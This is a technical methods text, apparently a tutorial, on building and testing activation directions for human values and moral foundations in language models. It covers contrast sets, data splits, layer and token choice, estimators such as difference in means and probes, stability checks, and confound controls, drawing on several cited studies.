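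**Matched neutral text** keeps a statement's topic, length and grammar but removes the value. For *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) built 240 pairs of moral and neutral sentences, 40 for each of six moral foundations (the usual five plus liberty), from 1,200 candidates that Claude Sonnet 4.6 modeled on hand-written examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier, was trained for each foundation. The six resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for directions built the same way for non-moral concepts. The moral directions therefore share something beyond the difference between having a theme and having none, which Reblitz-Richardson notes could be emotional charge. A security direction built against neutral sentences probably contains something similar, which would make it respond a little to every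 value.

A text can also be called neutral and still take a side. *Steering Geometry* calls its generated answers value-neutral, but all six strategies for writing them are ways of objecting. The answer says that the proposal is impractical, rests on wrong facts, failed elsewhere or has side effects, that existing institutions already deal with the problem, or that the value does not apply. The expressing answers support a claim and the contrast answers dispute it, so some of the difference must be between support and objection. The team checked 100 generated examples by hand, five per value, and judged 89 valid. Most of the failures either reintroduced the value or differed too little from the human answer. Five examples per value is too few to tell whether any one value had a serious problem.

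Using **the opposite value** as the contrast gives a larger separation, because the two sets of statements lie on either side of neutral. But the direction then measures security against novelty and independence in particular, so a sentence about a boring afternoon may score about the same as one about a beloved routine. Neutral sentences also have no fixed place on this scale, and a sentence that scores in the middle may express neither value or both.

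**Other values** are a good contrast for finding what is distinctive about a value, since they cancel the general sense that something matters. The result depends on which values the researcher includes. If the researcher contrasts security only with tradition, a neighbouring value, the security direction loses most of what the two share and may give texts about tradition low scores.

There is also an arithmetical trap. Suppose that a study has *n* values with equally many texts, and builds each direction by subtracting the average of all the others:

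v_k = μ_k − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠k} μ_j

The *n* directions then add up to zero for any model, so some pairs must have negative cosine similarity. If the directions have equal lengths, the average similarity between pairs is exactly −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten values and −0.25 for five moral foundations. Subtracting the average direction afterwards, as *Steering Geometry* does, also makes the directions add up to zero. A negative similarity between security and stimulation is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as opposed. The better evidence is which pairs are negative and by how much.

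**Breaches of mere convention** are a suitable contrast for statements that show a value being violated. Yu and colleagues took the idea from research on moral development, which separates moral wrongs from conventional ones. Their scenes of odd but harmless behaviour have the same form as their scenes of cruelty or betrayal, so subtracting one from the other cancels the form and some of the disapproval. They used this contrast when they wanted to isolate one moral foundation from the others. The direction still contains moral seriousness and apparently some emotional intensity. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the convention scenes stayed close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.13, while the scenes for the moral foundations varied more, with standard deviations from 0.21 to 0.31.

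For most purposes, it is best to build the direction by contrasting statements of the value with matched neutral text, and to save statements of other values and of the opposite value for testing. A direction built this way also responds to values in general, and testing it on the saved statements can show how large that response is.

### How ConVA matched its pairs

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, whose method is called ConVA, includes a test of generated data. The test started with two prompts to GPT-4o, one for 100 sentences that exemplify "the promotion and embodiment" of a Schwartz value and one for 100 sentences expressing disagreement with it. For the value of security, the paper then lists the 25 most frequent words on each side, leaving out common ones such as "the".

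The expressing and contrast lists each had 25 words and shared only three: "public", "personal" and "security". Among the words found only on the expressing side, "online", "digital" and "financial" were some of the most frequent. "Social", "individual" and "policies" led the words found only on the contrast side. GPT-4o had written largely about cybersecurity and money, which the authors attribute to how often "security" occurs together with "digital". A classifier could have separated the two sets by detecting mentions of computers.

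For their second attempt they wrote four prompts per value, asking for first-person sentences, third-person sentences, first-person questions and third-person questions. Each prompt described the value, asked for a wide range of themes and produced 25 texts, for a total of 100 per value. GPT-4o then rewrote each text so that the main character voluntarily acted in the opposite way, keeping the grammar and sentence structure as close as possible to the original. The prompt also required the new text to justify the character's behaviour and not to hint that it was wrong. Without that instruction, the contrast texts might have contained a lot of implicit criticism, and the direction would have partly separated approval from disapproval.

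| Most frequent words, "security" texts | Plain prompts | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the expressing list | 22 (online, digital, financial) | 8 (safe, secure, peace) |
| Only in the contrast list | 22 (social, individual, policies) | 8 (freely, unpredictability) |
| In both lists | 3 (public, personal, security) | 17 (family, financial, policies) |

The number of words found only on the expressing side fell from 22 to 8, and "financial" moved to the shared list. Directions from the matched pairs also steered the model better. The words that still differ include "safe", "secure" and "peace", which are ordinary words for the value, so a keyword search would still sort many of the pairs correctly. "Freely" and "unpredictability" show that the contrast texts express self-direction and stimulation, as an opposite-value contrast should. The test covers only the most common words for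 one value, and a word missing from a list of 25 may still occur in the texts.

Three labellers checked a sample of ten pairs for each of the ten values, 200 texts in all, and accepted 98%, 99% and 95% of them. These figures are far above the agreement that Kiesel and colleagues obtained, but the task was much easier, since the labellers only had to confirm that a text fitted the value it was written for, or its opposite. A text about strong passwords could pass as an example of security. The labellers also judged each text separately, so the high percentages don't show that the contexts within each pair matched.

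Some of the original bias may have survived. The ten vocabulary tokens that the finished security direction favours most in Llama-3-8B-Instruct include "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing", "installing" and "/security", which looks like part of a file path or web address. Ten tokens are weak evidence, and these may reflect how that model stores the word "security" more than anything in the 100 pairs. Still, one would not expect "Installing" or "/security" from texts about locked doors and stable governments.

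According to the paper, 100 pairs are sufficient, but its appendix gives reason to treat this as a rule of thumb. When directions in Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct were rebuilt from 80% of the data, the success rate of steering did not drop for hedonism or stimulation, but fell by about 13% to 40% for achievement and power. A direction that changes this much when 20 pairs are removed may well not be stable at 100. The test also covered only steering, and reading a value from activations could require a different number of pairs. It is better to build the direction from increasing numbers of pairs and stop when it no longer changes.

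### Checks on the texts

Several checks take only minutes and need no language model. The researcher should run them before computing any activations, while the texts are still easy to replace.

The length of the texts comes first, because averages that look alike can hide a large difference. Yu and colleagues report comparable lengths for their vignettes: 14.7 words on average for loyalty (standard deviation 1.5) and 11.9 for breaches of convention (standard deviation 1.8). If both sets have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the AUROC from length alone is

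AUROC ≈ Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²))

where m and s are the means and standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For loyalty this gives Φ(2.8 / 2.34), or about 0.88. Someone who knew only the number of words could tell a loyalty scene from a convention scene most of the time. For care the figure is 0.81, and for sanctity only about 0.61. The same formula applied to the sentiment scores gives about 0.76 for authority, whose scenes are more negative than the convention scenes. Yu and colleagues are right that the five foundations don't share one negative tone, but single foundations can still differ in tone from their contrast. Limits on individual pairs do not prevent this either. Reblitz-Richardson allowed a length ratio of up to 1.5 within a pair, and a set could satisfy that while one side was always the longer.

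The next check is to compare word frequencies. ConVA does this for the 25 most common words, which takes a few lines of code. A stricter check trains a classifier on word counts alone and scores it on the test texts. If the classifier reaches an AUROC of 0.95, vocabulary alone can explain the same score from a value direction.

The value's own name needs separate treatment. ConVA's prompts gave GPT-4o the name of each value and did not forbid its use. Five of the ten tokens that the finished universalism direction favoured most were forms of "universal", a word most people would be unlikely to use when writing about helping strangers or protecting forests. *Dual Mechanisms* told its generator to avoid naming the value when writing test dilemmas, and the same instruction works for statements. Where the name is unavoidable, as in human-written arguments, it should occur about equally often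 on both sides. Related words such as "safe" and "secure" should be counted too.

Duplicates are common in generated text, since a model asked for 25 examples tends to return to the same few ideas. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-paraphrases are harder to catch because they may share few words. For example, two of Yu and colleagues' generated scenes describe almost the same situation. In one, a woman mutters that a passenger's clothes look ridiculous, and in the other, a man loudly remarks that a passer-by looks pathetic. Comparing sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a text's meaning, finds many such cases, and someone should read the closest matches.

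### Splitting the texts

The test texts should show whether a direction works on material that was not used to build it. Most studies split their sentences at random, but with generated data this leaves the test texts too similar to the ones used to build the direction. Yu and colleagues' prompt for emotional harm, for example, asks for twelve scenes in each of ten settings. If a random 80% of the scenes were used to build the direction, each test scene would share its setting with about nine of them. A high score could then mean only that the model recognises emotional harm in those settings, such as mockery on public transport.

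The units that a split should keep together depend on how the researcher made the texts:

- **Pairs.** An expressing statement and its contrast go to the same side. Reblitz-Richardson split in this way, with 32 pairs for building and 8 for testing per foundation. Eight pairs are only 16 texts, so each mistake costs about 6 percentage points of accuracy.
- **Paraphrases.** Every rewording of a text stays with the original.
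- **Scenarios.** All texts about the same situation, setting or question stay together. With ten settings, one could build on eight and test on two.
- **Arguments.** Where one text appears under several values, all of its copies go to the same side. Otherwise the test of a security direction may include sentences that helped to build the direction for equality, which spoils any comparison between the two.
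- **Sources.** At least one source stays out of the building part altogether.

Holding out a whole source is the most demanding of these rules. Yu and colleagues built their directions from vignettes and tested them on a separate collection of Reddit posts, using only posts with one moral label on which the annotators were confident. People wrote those posts without a template, so a direction can't do better on them by using the differences in length between the vignette categories. *Steering Geometry* ran a weaker test, rebuilding its directions from 200 fresh examples per value. The correlation with Schwartz's circle in the 9-billion-parameter model fell only from 0.461 to 0.437, so the particular sample mattered little. But the fresh examples came from the same collection, and their contrast answers were written by the same procedure, so any flaw in that procedure would affect both sets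 of examples.

Most studies also need a third part for choices such as which layer to use, because picking the layer that scores best on the test texts inflates the score. The researcher should randomly assign scenarios and sources to the three parts and record the assignment before running the model. If there are few scenarios, the researcher should report their number as the sample size, because 24 sentences from two scenarios are closer to two observations than to 24.

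## Turning the statements into a direction

The researcher runs the statements through the model, keeps one activation per statement, and combines these activations into one vector. The hard part is choosing which token and layer to take the activations from and how to combine them. These choices can determine whether a study finds a representation.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They looked for a direction that represents whether a program is correct, which is easier to check than a value because you can run the program. They tried 576 combinations of method, data and model, and measured how often each direction ranked the one correct program above three incorrect ones. On BigCodeBench, one of their two benchmarks, the recipe from earlier work succeeded about 41% of the time, compared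 with 25% for guessing. Another recipe succeeded 71–77% of the time with the same models and programs. Anyone who tried only the first recipe would have concluded that the models barely represent correctness.

### Running the texts and choosing the tokens

The researcher can give the model a bare statement or put it inside a prompt. One of the prompts that Ribeiro and colleagues tested asks the model to consider how correct the code is. New texts then need the same prompt. Directions built with it, and read at the last token, succeeded 63–69% of the time on test programs with the prompt and 37–55% on programs without it. Another prompt tells the model to write a correct program or an incorrect one, depending on which set the text belongs to, so the difference in instructions becomes part of the direction. A prompt telling the model to value security would have the same effect, which a bare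 statement avoids.

Most studies reduce a statement's activations at each layer to a single vector, either by taking the last token's activation or by averaging across all its tokens. In "Nobody in this house goes to sleep until someone locks the front door.", the last token is the full stop. Only its activation can draw on the whole sentence, but the model also uses that activation to predict what comes next. If the statements that express the value end in full stops and some contrast statements end in question marks, the direction will partly represent punctuation.

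Yu and colleagues used the activations at the last token. So did Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), who studied seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. Yu and colleagues also ran each text through the model ten times and averaged the results to reduce randomness. This probably made little difference, because a model computes almost the same activations each time it processes the same text, and the variation that matters is between texts.

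Reblitz-Richardson averaged over the whole text instead:

ā = (1/T) Σₜ aₜ

Here T is the number of tokens and aₜ the activation for token t. The average depends less on any single token, but it dilutes a value that becomes apparent only late in the text. In the sentence about the front door, nine of the 14 activations come before the word "locks". The average also strongly reflects the text's vocabulary, because each activation partly encodes its own token. Many models produce an unusually large activation for the first token of any text, so researchers often leave it out.

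When the texts are the model's own replies, the average can cover the reply and omit the user's question. This captures the activations while the model writes something that expresses the value, and these may differ from its activations while it reads someone else's words. The researchers behind *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* used this method and compared it with averages over only the first, middle or last five tokens of each reply. They added each resulting direction to the model's activations and measured how far its answers moved on a six-point values questionnaire. For directions from unprompted replies, the results were:

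| Tokens averaged | Change in Qwen2.5-7B | Change in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | +2.43 | +1.42 |
| First five | +2.10 | −0.12 |
| Middle five | +0.13 | −1.41 |
| Last five | +0.96 | −1.34 |

They concluded that information about a value is spread over the whole reply. The result could also mean that a five-token average is noisier. The comparison multiplied every vector by the same number, and the published formula does not scale the vectors to equal length, so some may have changed the activations more than others.

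Whether it is better to average over tokens or use only the last one can depend on the kind of text. With difference in means and no extra prompt, Ribeiro and colleagues got 71–77% on BigCodeBench by averaging over the program and 48–54% from the last token. On HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, they got 50–64% by averaging and 65–75% from the last token. A single run of the model produces the activations for every token and layer, so the researcher can save both versions and compare them on validation texts.

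### Choosing the layer

Middle layers usually work best. *Dual Mechanisms* searched for the best layer separately for each of the ten values in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The best layer was between 12 and 15 in every case except security in unprompted replies, where it was layer 8. In the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the chosen layers ranged from 0 to 27. Values may be organised less regularly in the smaller model, but a likelier explanation for such a wide spread is that the differences between layers are mostly noise.

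The safe procedure is to build a direction for every layer, score each one on the validation texts, and use the test texts only once, at the layer with the best validation score. Ribeiro and colleagues did this, and also reported the accuracy at whichever layer did best on the test programs. Averaged over their difference-in-means directions, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 56.7% at the layer chosen on validation data and 61.6% at the layer that did best on the test programs. On HumanEval, the two figures were 52.8% and 61.7%. Choosing the layer on the test data would therefore have overstated accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

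The inflation is larger with small test sets. Suppose a direction has a true accuracy of 75% at each of 16 layers, and the test set has 16 texts. If the layers made independent errors, the best of them would score about 92% on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. Reblitz-Richardson used test sets about this small and reported that every moral foundation reached 100% at some layer, but warned that even 16 correct answers out of 16 are compatible with a true accuracy of 79%.

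Unless they stated otherwise, Xu and colleagues also reported accuracy for the layer that did best on the test data. This inflates the accuracy, but the effect should be small because six of their seven test sets contained between 398 and 4,564 pairs. In *Dual Mechanisms*, the researchers chose the layer where steering changed the questionnaire scores most, averaged over ten strengths, and then used the same questionnaire as one of their tests. The study's stronger evidence comes from two other tests, a set of dilemmas and a set of real user queries, which the researchers did not use to choose the layer.

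Validation texts also have to resemble the texts on which the researcher will use the direction. Ribeiro and colleagues built some directions from artificial pairs, in which the incorrect program was a copy of the correct one with a single bug. This method succeeded on only 19.6% of the ordinary BigCodeBench tasks when they chose the layer using more pairs of this kind, compared with 32.9% when they chose it using ordinary tasks. Likewise, someone who wants to read a value in conversations should choose the layer using conversations, even if the direction comes from single sentences.

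Accuracy sometimes doesn't help in choosing a layer because probes do well at every layer. In OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson's probes reached at least 87.5% accuracy at all 16 layers. The earliest layers do little more than look up the words, so high accuracy there suggests that vocabulary alone can separate many of the pairs. Harder validation texts, such as ones without the typical vocabulary, would better show which layers represent the meaning.

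### Combining the activations

The methods for combining activations are easiest to compare by hand in a small model, so suppose that activations have only three entries. The first measures the value, say security. The second measures a topic, money and computers, and the third measures something that all texts share, such as being English prose. In a real model nobody knows in advance which direction corresponds to the value, and the methods estimate it. Two statements expressing security, both about safe online banking, have the activations (2, 3, 10) and (2, 1, 10).

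The simplest estimator is the **plain average** of the expressing statements:

μ₊ = (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ

The plain average here is (2, 2, 10). Its cosine similarity with the value axis is only 2/√(2² + 2² + 10²) = 0.19, because most of its length lies along the third axis. For the same reason, plain averages for any two values would look nearly identical. The method needs no contrast statements, but the result represents text in general more than security.

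**Difference in means** subtracts the average of the contrast statements:

δ = μ₊ − μ₋

With two unrelated contrast statements, both (0, 0, 10), the result is (2, 2, 0). The third entry cancels, and the cosine with the value axis rises to 0.71. The topic remains in the second entry because the contrast statements have nothing to do with money or computers. With matched contrast statements, (0, 3, 10) and (0, 1, 10), the result is (2, 0, 0) and the cosine is 1. Many studies subtract within each pair and then average the results, as Xu and colleagues did. This gives the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

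A new text's projection score is the length of its activation along the direction:

s(x) = v · a(x) / ‖v‖

For example, a text about a locked door might have the activation (2, 0, 10), and an advert for a laptop (0, 4, 10). The direction from the unrelated contrast scores the advert 2.83 and the door text 1.41, which is the wrong order. The direction from the matched contrast scores the advert 0 and the door text 2.

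*Dual Mechanisms* cites Belrose's 2023 theoretical argument for difference in means. If a linear function of the activation, with weights w, predicts the label better than a constant guess, then w · δ must be positive. Otherwise the function's average output would be no higher on the expressing statements than on the contrast statements, and a constant would do at least as well on the usual measures of error. Every useful linear predictor of the label therefore points at least partly along δ, which makes δ a safe choice when we don't know which predictor's direction the model uses. But the argument is only about predicting the labels, so if the labelled sets also differ in topic, δ will include that difference.

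Studies of several values often **subtract the grand mean**, the average μ̄ over all K values:

v_k = μ_k − μ̄ = ((K − 1)/K)(μ_k − average of the other values)

The second half of the equation shows that, with equally many texts per value, subtracting the grand mean gives a shorter vector in the same direction as the difference in means between one value and all the others. Yu and colleagues, who contrasted each moral foundation with the rest, could therefore have subtracted the grand mean instead. In the small model, the grand mean of the two expressing statements and the two unrelated ones is (1, 1, 10). Subtracting it from the plain average leaves (1, 1, 0), which has the same direction as the difference in means, (2, 2, 0).

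The **first principal component** is the direction along which a set of points varies most. Applied to the differences dᵢ within pairs, it is the vector u of length 1 that maximises

Σᵢ (u · (dᵢ − d̄))²

where d̄ is the average difference. The reason to use it is that, if the value causes most of the variation, the method keeps the value and discards everything else as noise. There is a trap in subtracting d̄, however. With the unrelated contrast, the differences are (2, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and subtracting their average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). The first principal component is then the topic axis, whose cosine with the value axis is 0. The subtraction has removed what the pairs have in common, which is the value. One remedy is to subtract in the opposite order for half of the pairs. Here that gives the same direction as difference in means. The sign of a principal component is also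 arbitrary, so one has to set it by checking which way labelled examples fall.

A **linear probe** learns weights w and a constant b that separate the two sets, usually by minimising the logistic loss

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · aᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is 1 for expressing statements and −1 for contrast statements. The direction is w. Unlike difference in means, a probe takes into account how widely the texts in each set are scattered. If both sets have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which reduces the weight on directions where texts of the same kind already vary a lot. When the scatter is equal in all directions, the probe and difference in means agree.

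With the unrelated contrast, a probe that leaves the widest gap between the two sets has the direction (2, 1, 0). It gives the topic half the weight that difference in means does, because the expressing statement nearer to the other set has only a 1 on the topic axis.

| Method | Contrast statements | Direction | Cosine with value axis | Score, locked door | Score, advert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
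| Plain average | None | (2, 2, 10) | 0.19 | 10.01 | 10.39 |
| Difference in means | Unrelated | (2, 2, 0) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| First principal component | Unrelated | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Linear probe | Unrelated | (2, 1, 0) | 0.89 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Difference in means | Matched | (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, the choice of contrast matters more than the choice of method. With the unrelated contrast, no method ranks the text about the door above the advert. The probe comes closest, scoring the two equally. Difference in means, the probe, and the principal component with half the pairs reversed all recover the value axis exactly with the matched contrast.

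### What comparisons of the methods have found

Difference in means has done best in most of the published comparisons. Ribeiro and colleagues found that it beat the first principal component on both of their benchmarks. The method for computing the direction was the only choice they tested where the same option did better on both. Xu and colleagues found difference in means slightly better than principal components on their value concepts, with between 409 and 18,254 training pairs per concept.

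Principal components can fail completely when there are few pairs. Reblitz-Richardson had 32 pairs per moral foundation and activations with 2,048 entries. The first principal component explained only 8–11% of the variation in the paired differences, and its cosine with the probe direction was between 0.07 and 0.26. Probe weights and difference in means agreed much better, with cosines of 0.67 to 0.72, but were still more than 40 degrees apart. The difference-in-means directions contained more of what all the foundations share, and the probe weights were more specific to each foundation.

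A probe can also separate texts well without giving the best direction for changing the model. In *Dual Mechanisms*, logistic probes classified replies with an F1 of about 0.95, but steering Qwen2.5-7B with their weights raised the questionnaire score by 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for difference in means. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 0.88 and 1.45 points. As with the token windows, some of the difference may come from the lengths of the vectors.

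The choice of texts can matter more than the method, token or prompt. When Ribeiro and colleagues also varied the source of the programs used to build the directions, the source accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy on BigCodeBench, and the method, token and prompt together accounted for 16%. On HumanEval, those three accounted for 42% and the source for 18%.

Their results also suggest that exact matching can have a drawback, though it has none in the small model. The directions built from programs with a single inserted bug reached 83.3% on new pairs of the same kind, but did worse than guessing on independently written programs. Directions built from independently written attempts reached 56.7% on the same task. On HumanEval the loss was only about 5 points. The tightly matched pairs seem to have produced a direction specific to inserted bugs, which did not extend to the mistakes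 models make when they write code themselves. A direction built from security statements in which one clause has been swapped could have a similar problem, so it's sensible to build a second direction from looser pairs and check that the two agree.

### How many statements are enough

A probe for activations with 2,048 entries has 2,049 parameters. With 32 pairs, it has only 64 texts to learn from, and many different sets of weights will separate them perfectly. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the direction is well determined. The result can also depend on the random starting weights, because plain gradient descent changes the weights only within the space spanned by the 64 activations, and the part outside that space keeps its starting value. Reblitz-Richardson found that an early analysis without a fixed random seed had produced a spurious pattern in the similarities between directions,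 which disappeared when the seed was fixed. Starting the weights at zero avoids this source of noise.

The usual check on stability is bootstrap resampling, which draws 32 pairs at random from the original 32, with replacement, so that some pairs repeat and others are left out. The direction is then rebuilt from the new sample and its cosine similarity with the original is computed. Reblitz-Richardson did this 200 times for each foundation and layer and called a direction stable if the average cosine exceeded 0.8. In OLMo-2 1B, nearly all the directions from layers 6 to 15 passed. In layers 0 to 5, the averages were between 0.74 and 0.80, and most directions failed. In the larger OLMo-2 7B, with 4,096 entries per activation, 110 of the 192 combinations of foundation and layer passed.

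These numbers are less reassuring than they look. For difference in means, one can estimate what they imply. Let δ be the difference that an unlimited supply of texts would give, n the number of pairs, and V the variance of the paired differences, summed over all entries of the activation. The error in the estimated direction has a squared length of about V/n. Each entry contributes little to V, but there are thousands of them. With r = V/(n‖δ‖²), the expected cosines are roughly:

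- 1/√(1 + r) between the estimated direction and the true one
- 1/(1 + r) between two directions built from separate sets of n pairs
- √((1 + r)/(1 + 2r)) between a bootstrap direction and the original

The bootstrap cosine never falls much below 0.71, even if the two sets of texts do not differ, because every resample reuses the original pairs. A bootstrap cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 1.3. The direction would then have a cosine of 0.66 with the true one, and directions from two fresh sets of 32 pairs would have a cosine of 0.44 with each other. Reblitz-Richardson's averages of 0.74 to 0.80 are probably not far above the minimum, though the minimum may be somewhat different for the probe weights used there. The directions classify held-out sentences almost perfectly, so they are not pure noise, but their exact angles are much less certain than their accuracy.

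It is better to split the pairs into two halves, build a direction from each, and take the cosine c between them. Noise alone would give a c near 0. Two directions built from separate full-sized sets would have an expected cosine of about 2c/(1 + c). The square root of that value estimates the cosine between the direction built from all the pairs and the true direction.

The same formulas give a rough estimate of how many statements a study needs. If 32 pairs produce a bootstrap cosine of exactly 0.8, a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction would take about 175 pairs, and 0.95 would take about 380. Fewer are enough if the direction only has to separate clear cases. Xu and colleagues report that a small number of samples was enough to recognise their concepts. A study that compares the angles between directions needs more, because noise pushes the cosines between them towards 0.

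Resampling cannot detect a flaw that all the texts share; that takes a second source of texts. Reblitz-Richardson rebuilt the directions in OLMo-2 7B from 30 published vignettes, five per foundation, and compared them with the directions from the original 240 pairs. The cosines were positive for every foundation but low, between 0.07 and 0.21. Low values are to be expected with so few vignettes, but they show that directions built from two sets of texts about the same foundation may differ greatly.

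### Features and neurons

A single direction may combine several things that the model represents separately. Suppose a model has one feature for household safety and another for national defence, and we describe each activation using only these two features. A text about a locked door might have the activation (2, 0) and a text about an army (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1), and each text scores 1.41 along that direction, as does a text with a little of both, (1, 1). The separate features distinguish these three texts, but the score along the combined direction does not.

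Sparse autoencoders are a way of finding such features. They are networks trained to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ + b

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(h) is the feature's strength in this activation (zero for most features), and b is a constant vector. Yu and colleagues used autoencoders that other researchers had trained. For each moral foundation, they took the direction found by contrasting the foundation's vignettes with breaches of convention, ranked all features by their cosine similarity to it, and kept the top-ranked ones. To find out what a feature responds to, they ran 50,000 web documents through the model and collected the passages where the feature was strongest, with 64 tokens on each side. GPT-5.1 then described what the passages had in common, and people checked the descriptions.

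Ranking features by cosine has a weakness: it can select a feature that is never active on the statements themselves. The formula for the autoencoder suggests an alternative. Averaging it over each set and subtracting gives

δ = Σᵢ (f̄ᵢ⁺ − f̄ᵢ⁻) dᵢ + e

where f̄ᵢ⁺ and f̄ᵢ⁻ are the feature's average strengths on the expressing and contrast statements, and e is the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. This breaks the value direction into contributions that the researcher can read one by one. In the small model, the direction (2, 2, 0) would appear as two equal contributions, one from security and one from money and computers, and the mistake in the contrast would be obvious. A large e means that the list of features leaves out much of the direction. The method also requires an autoencoder trained for that model and layer, which often doesn't exist.

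Other researchers look for neurons. After combining information from earlier tokens, each layer passes the activation through a large set of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the activation by its input weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds its output vector to the residual stream in proportion to the result. Neurons are already part of the model, so finding them requires no extra training. But as Yu and colleagues note, a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated concepts.

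Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method called ValueLocate for their paper *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*. It covers Schwartz's four wider groups of values and works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes second-person descriptions of people who hold a value and of people who hold its reverse, along with everyday questions that involve a choice.
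2. The model under study receives a description and a question, and the researcher adds up each neuron's activation over all the tokens.
3. The researcher records the share of prompts for which this total is positive, once for the value (p⁺) and once for its reverse (p⁻).
4. A neuron counts as supporting the value if p⁺ − p⁻ is at least 3 percentage points, and as opposing it if the difference is −3 points or lower.

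For example, a neuron with a positive total in 41% of the prompts about conservation and 36% of those about its reverse would count as a conservation neuron. Su and colleagues chose the 3-point threshold by testing the effects of changing the selected neurons' activations. At that threshold, the value still came through strongly in the model's answers and the quality of the text had stabilised.

The method takes little compute, but its measure is crude. It counts how often a neuron's total is positive and ignores its size, so it would miss a neuron that is always active but twice as strongly for conservation. The prompts also contain a description of the value, and some of the selected neurons may respond to the words in it. With so many neurons, some may also be selected by chance. If the researcher runs 3,750 independent prompts on each side, a neuron that is unrelated to the value and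 active in half of them would pass the threshold about 1% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, has roughly 459,000 neurons, so several thousand could pass by chance. The real number would be lower if many neurons are rarely active or if both sides share the same questions. The researcher could estimate it by repeating the procedure with the value and reverse labels shuffled.

*Dual Mechanisms* starts from the directions instead. It calculates how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the plane spanned by two directions for the same value, one from unprompted and one from prompted replies, and keeps the neurons with the largest share, for example the top 15%. It then sorts these neurons by whether their output vectors point along what the two directions have in common or towards one of them. For security, automatic descriptions of the most active shared neurons mentioned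 institutional risk and safety. Neurons found only with the prompted direction responded mostly to explicit definitions and to keywords such as "warning" and "threat". The main benefit of examining neurons as well as a single direction is that it can reveal that part of an apparent representation of security is a response to alarming words. But because the method selects neurons by their match to the directions, it inherits any flaw in them. If the contrast statements left a topic in the direction, the method will find neurons for that topic too.

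## Checking that the direction is specific to the value

A direction can score well on held-out texts because it tracks something that accompanies the value in those texts. Matching each statement with a contrast reduces this risk, but no matching is perfect, so the finished direction needs its own tests. The table lists other properties that a direction for security may track, with sentences that have those properties but don't express security. A specific direction should give all of these sentences low scores.

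| What the direction may track | Text that should score low | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The museum's new exhibition covers three centuries of lock-making. | A classifier that uses only word counts |
| The value's name | The library keeps books on social security law upstairs. | Decoding the direction into words |
| Style | Citizens, demand longer opening hours for our galleries! | Texts of other values in the same format |
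| Length | Any neutral sentence as long as the longest security statements | A classifier that uses only length |
| Emotional tone | The last scene of the film terrified the whole cinema. | A separate direction for the emotion |
| General approval | Quitting her safe job was the best decision she ever made. | Texts that praise the opposite value |
| Moral content of any kind | He gave his lunch to the new boy. | Texts of other values, and non-moral concepts built the same way |

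One sentence of each kind is weak evidence, but with about fifty of each, the researcher can compute the AUROC for separating the security statements from each of the other sets. An AUROC near 1 against the frightening sentences means that fear alone doesn't produce a high score, while one near 0.5 means that the scores don't separate security from fear.

### Controls for words, chance and tone

The word-count classifier that checks the texts for differences in vocabulary is also the simplest baseline for the finished direction. The most informative test pairs are those the classifier ranks in the wrong order. If the direction ranks most of them correctly, it reflects more than word choice.

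Shuffling the labels shows how high a score the procedure can reach by luck. For each training pair, the researcher randomly chooses which text to label as expressing the value, then trains the probe, chooses the layer and scores the test texts exactly as before. Repeating this a hundred times gives a distribution of lucky scores to compare with the real one. For example, with 16 test texts and 16 layers whose errors are independent, the best layer would be right about 72% of the time on average, even though the probe had learned nothing. Accuracy on the training texts doesn't help, because a probe trained on a few dozen texts can fit almost any labelling.

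A probe can beat a shuffled-label baseline by detecting topic or tone instead of the value. Shuffling breaks the labels' link with all three, so a probe that detects burglars would beat the baseline easily.

Decoding the direction means multiplying it with the vector of every token in the vocabulary and reading the tokens with the largest products. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, the paper that introduced ConVA, did this for ten values in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The top tokens for conformity included "compliance", "adherence" and "loyalty", which fit the value. Nearly all the top tokens for benevolence were forms or fragments of "volunteer", so that direction may represent something narrower than care for the people in one's life. Of the ten tokens for self-direction, only "empowered", "independence" and "self" are obviously connected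 with the value, and several of the others are fragments of code.

These lists come from layer 31, at the end of the network, where activations are closest to the vocabulary. ConVA doesn't steer the last five layers, because changes there made the text less fluent, so the lists describe directions that the method doesn't use. A good middle-layer direction may well produce an unreadable list, so decoding is better at revealing a bad direction than at confirming a good one.

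For emotional tone, one can build a second direction from frightening and calm sentences that have nothing to do with security. Call it s, scaled to length 1. Subtracting its share from the value direction gives

v′ = v − (v · s)s

If the AUROC on the test texts falls from 0.90 to 0.60 with v′, most of the original direction was fear. If it barely falls, fear was not the main explanation, or at least not the part of fear that s captures. The method can also remove too much, because people who care about security often write about danger, and some of the fear may be part of the value as readers understand it.

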